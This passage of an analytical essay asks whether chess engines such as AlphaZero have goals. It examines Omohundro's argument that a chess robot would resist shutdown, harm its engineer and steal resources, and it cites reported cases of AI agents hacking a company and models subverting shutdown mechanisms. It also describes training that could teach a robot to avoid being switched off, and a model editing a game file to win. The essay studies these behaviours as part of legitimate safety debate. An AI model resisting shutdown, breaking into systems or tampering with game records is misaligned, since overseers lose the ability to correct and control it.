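Chess endings with few pieces avoid this problem, because a tablebase gives the exact result of every move. Researchers could have Leela's network choose moves in thousands of these positions, first on its own and then with search, and score each set of moves for the goal of winning. They could then count stalemate as a win in the search but not the network, as in the devaluation test suggested for AlphaZero, and score the searching system's new moves against a tablebase built for that rule. If the new moves fit the new goal better than the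 old ones did, the difference would show how far the system adapts when its moves have different effects.

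## Does the aim of winning reach beyond the board?

Scoring a program's moves in chess endings can show how well the aim of winning explains its choices among legal moves. But a person who wants to win also does things that aren't moves, such as charging the laptop before an online game. Whether a chess program's aim could extend that far matters in debates about AI risk, because one of the best-known arguments in them begins with a chess-playing robot.

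### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He derives these behaviors from the robot's goal of playing chess, without supposing that anyone would program them in.

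A fuller version comes from Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*. There the robot's utility is the number of games it wins against good players. The argument goes as follows:

1. If someone unplugs the robot, it will win no more games.
2. Preventing this therefore increases the number of games it can expect to win, so the robot adopts staying plugged in as a subgoal.
3. If it expects the engineer to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the engineer permanently. Its utility gives no weight to the harm.

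The robot would also play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to steal both. If someone tried to make it play checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess.

The conclusion depends heavily on counting future games. Suppose the robot wins 15 games a day and its owner plans to unplug it tonight. Resisting would use up today's playing time and have only a 10% chance of working, but success would give the robot another year. Resisting would therefore yield about 548 expected wins (0.1 × 365 × 15), compared with the 15 it would give up. If the robot's utility covered only the current game, it would have no reason to resist once that game was over.

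Omohundro (2007) calls these tendencies drives because they would arise from almost any goal. He writes in the abstract that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", but he allows for a few odd exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

### Why AlphaZero doesn't resist being switched off

AlphaZero plays chess far better than any program of 2008, but it has no way to form these subgoals because its actions, its model of their consequences and its objective are all limited to the game.

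AlphaZero can only consider and play legal moves, and none of them would protect its power supply or get it more processors. More computation would help it win, so Omohundro's robot would try to get as much as possible in its place. In the 2017 match against Stockfish, DeepMind even fixed the time AlphaZero had for each move.

The search represents only board positions, so none of the lines it examines ends with an engineer unplugging the machine. The frozen network also receives no information about the room, so its move probabilities don't change when someone stands next to the switch.

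AlphaZero's objective is the result of a single game, and its value network predicts nothing beyond that game. During training, the next game begins regardless of who won the last, so self-play never rewards a network for keeping itself in use.

The limited set of actions can't be the whole explanation, because a player who expected an interruption could respond to it with ordinary chess moves. Suppose there is a 1% chance on each turn that someone will unplug the computer, which would count as a failure to win. If nobody does, one plan has a 97% chance of winning in 10 moves, and another has a 99% chance of winning in 60. With the risk of unplugging included, the quick plan's chance of winning is 0.97 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 88%, and the slow plan's is 0.99 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 54%. A player who accounted for that risk would choose the quick plan. AlphaZero would choose the slow one if its estimates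 were accurate, because it values early and late wins equally and doesn't account for the risk of being unplugged.

AlphaZero affects the world outside the game. A large search heats the processors and can fill a computer's memory, which may force other programs to close. But the search doesn't compare moves by these effects, so they aren't part of its aim.

### Why this doesn't refute Omohundro

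Omohundro was describing a different kind of system from AlphaZero. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a talk about the paper, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking actions in the world. He assumes it can predict, to some extent, what those actions will lead to, including changes to its own software. A robot that can hire a chess tutor has a much wider choice of actions than AlphaZero.

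Omohundro later condensed the argument into one sentence: if a system's goal is to play good chess, and being turned off would prevent that, it should try to avoid being turned off (2016, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*). But a system can have a reason to do something and be unable to act on it. Someone with a nut allergy has a good reason to refuse a cake made with almonds, but will eat it if they don't know what is in it. AlphaZero likewise doesn't know that it can be turned off, and unlike the person with the allergy, it can't be told.

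Omohundro said in the talk that almost every "sufficiently powerful" AI system would develop these drives through learning and self-improvement. If "powerful" means good at a task, AlphaZero is a counterexample, because it went from random moves to superhuman chess without acquiring any of them. The claim is plausible only if "powerful" means able to model the world and itself and to act on what it finds.

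*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht, goes further and calls the chess robot's behaviour impossible by definition. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers gave it, so extra computing power could never lead it to look for strategies outside chess. That is right about AlphaZero. But the post concedes that a program with a wider search space might well find the strategies Omohundro fears, and its example is a military drone that has been taught chess and kills its opponent. The post treats this as too obvious to be an objection, yet Omohundro needs only the conditional claim that a system with enough options, and an aim as simple as winning at chess, would have a reason to use those options badly.

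### Does a chess engine want to win?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use chess engines for nearly the opposite purpose, to argue that a machine can want things. This is part of their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. When Stockfish defends its pieces, sets traps, exploits openings and ends up winning, they write, "we'll describe it as 'wanting' to win" (quoted in Kraus, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, 2025).

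*Resources for Chapter 3*, in the book's online supplement, explains that a system wants something, in their sense, if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting to changes. They aren't claiming that Stockfish has feelings. Soares's earlier essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* applies this definition to chess. A program that wins however you move reliably steers the board into positions where you are checkmated.

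*The Problem*, an introduction to the same argument from MIRI, the institute Soares heads, adds that Stockfish has a rigid goal but flexible means. Opponents can't persuade it to go easy on them out of fairness or mercy, but if they block its plan, it immediately finds another.

Wanting in this sense comes in degrees. *The Road to Wanting*, another part of the book's supplement, starts with thermostats, then turns to a digger wasp that the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described in 1915. The wasp drags a cricket to her burrow, goes inside to check it, then comes out to fetch the cricket. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and she did this forty times. A wasp from another colony took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares count dropping a routine that keeps failing as a step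 towards wanting. By that measure, KataGo is uneven. It adjusts to every reply within a game, but with its weights fixed it can repeat a failure much as Fabre's first wasp did, losing a ring of stones in game after game.

They claim more broadly that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things. Stockfish is a weak example because programmers wrote its search. The Sokoban network is a better one because its ability to plan came from training alone.

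The post *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025) objects that goal-oriented behaviour is a property of a system's training and isn't evidence of independent agency. Its author thinks that treating computers as agents replaces an account of the mechanism with a metaphor. But AlphaZero's mechanism compares moves by their predicted results, so "steering towards a win" describes it fairly. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the program's aim from its makers' aims, noting that Deep Blue steered only the chessboard while its engineers wanted scientific fame and promotion at IBM.

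### Strength and breadth

A more damaging objection is that this steering stops as soon as anything happens outside the game. If you overturn the board or refuse to make its moves, AlphaZero will do nothing. The essay *Chess bots do not have goals* adds that chess programs don't seek out more games to win, and don't respond to an illegal move by claiming victory or cheating in return. The essay accepts that "trying to win" describes a program's choice among legal moves very well. But many goals would produce the same moves but different behaviour outside the game, and nothing in chess training favours one of these goals over another.

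That last point is strong. If a system trained only on chess gained control of a robot's arms, we couldn't tell from its record on the board whether it would protect its power supply, ignore it or knock it over. The essay's claim that chess programs have no goals at all is less convincing, because it requires a goal to predict behaviour outside the domain where the system can act. Someone driving to the airport has the goal of getting there even if they have no idea how to fly the plane.

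A MIRI staff member replies in the same discussion that chess systems are safe because they aren't general, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". A chess program has so few possible outputs that someone could list them all in advance and check that none is dangerous. The essay's author then suggests that narrow training matters more than the number of outputs. A language model can write almost anything, but the author thinks training it to play chess well wouldn't make it want to win in any other setting. The author offers no experiment to support this, and a model trained on a wide range of tasks might carry more over from one task to another.

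Both sides would do better to separate how strongly a system pursues a goal from how broadly it does so. Strength is how reliably the system reaches an outcome when something gets in the way. Breadth is the range of facts it can take into account and actions it can use. AlphaZero pursues a win extremely strongly within a tiny range, while a tourist who half-heartedly plans to see a museum can draw on a vast range of facts and actions but may give up when it rains. Running AlphaZero's search for ten times as long makes its pursuit of a win stronger but no broader, because every position it adds to the search tree is still a chess position.

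Chess engines therefore support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a machine can pursue an outcome relentlessly, but they aren't evidence that such pursuit spreads from one domain to another. MIRI expects broader systems to be goal-directed too, because long projects in a surprising world can't succeed without persistence and skill at getting around obstacles. This argument is reasonable, but it has to be tested on systems that work outside games.

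### Learning outside games

David Silver would like to build such systems. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose systems that learn from their own interactions and observations rather than from human data alone, according to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Crouse's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (2025) reports that they see these agents as the path to "superhuman intelligence". VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* notes that Silver and Sutton's paper is conceptual, so it offers a proposal rather than a result.

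AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself instead of human games. Learning this way in an open setting is much harder, because no rules specify exactly what each action leads to, and there is often no final score. A system that did so would also lack the limits that keep AlphaZero's aim on the board. Its actions would have effects outside a game, it would have to learn those effects, and its rewards might continue indefinitely.

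Under these conditions, training could teach a system to avoid being switched off even if it had no concept of a switch. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per parcel. It delivers 40 a day if it takes a short corridor and 36 if it goes the long way round. On 30% of the days when it uses the corridor, someone finds it in the way and switches it off at midday, after 20 parcels. The corridor then averages 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34 parcels a day, so training favours the long route. If the designers left the interrupted days out of the training data, the corridor would average 40 and the robot would learn to use it. The designers can therefore counteract this drive, as Omohundro allows, once they notice it.

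The tool-using agents of 2026, language models that can run programs and send messages over networks, already act in a much wider domain than any board-game player. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents together hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This reach doesn't show that an agent has Omohundro's drives, since it could break into a computer to complete its current task and be indifferent to what happens to the agent itself afterwards. A reader's comment in the newsletter of Human Progress cites separate tests by Palisade Research in which several language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task.

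In those tests, as in Omohundro's argument, staying switched on was useful for achieving another goal. The models could interfere with being shut down because the shutdown mechanism was part of the environment they were working in. Similarly, a language model asked to win at chess might play far worse than AlphaZero, but if it controlled the computer running the game, it could also edit the file that records the positions of the pieces.
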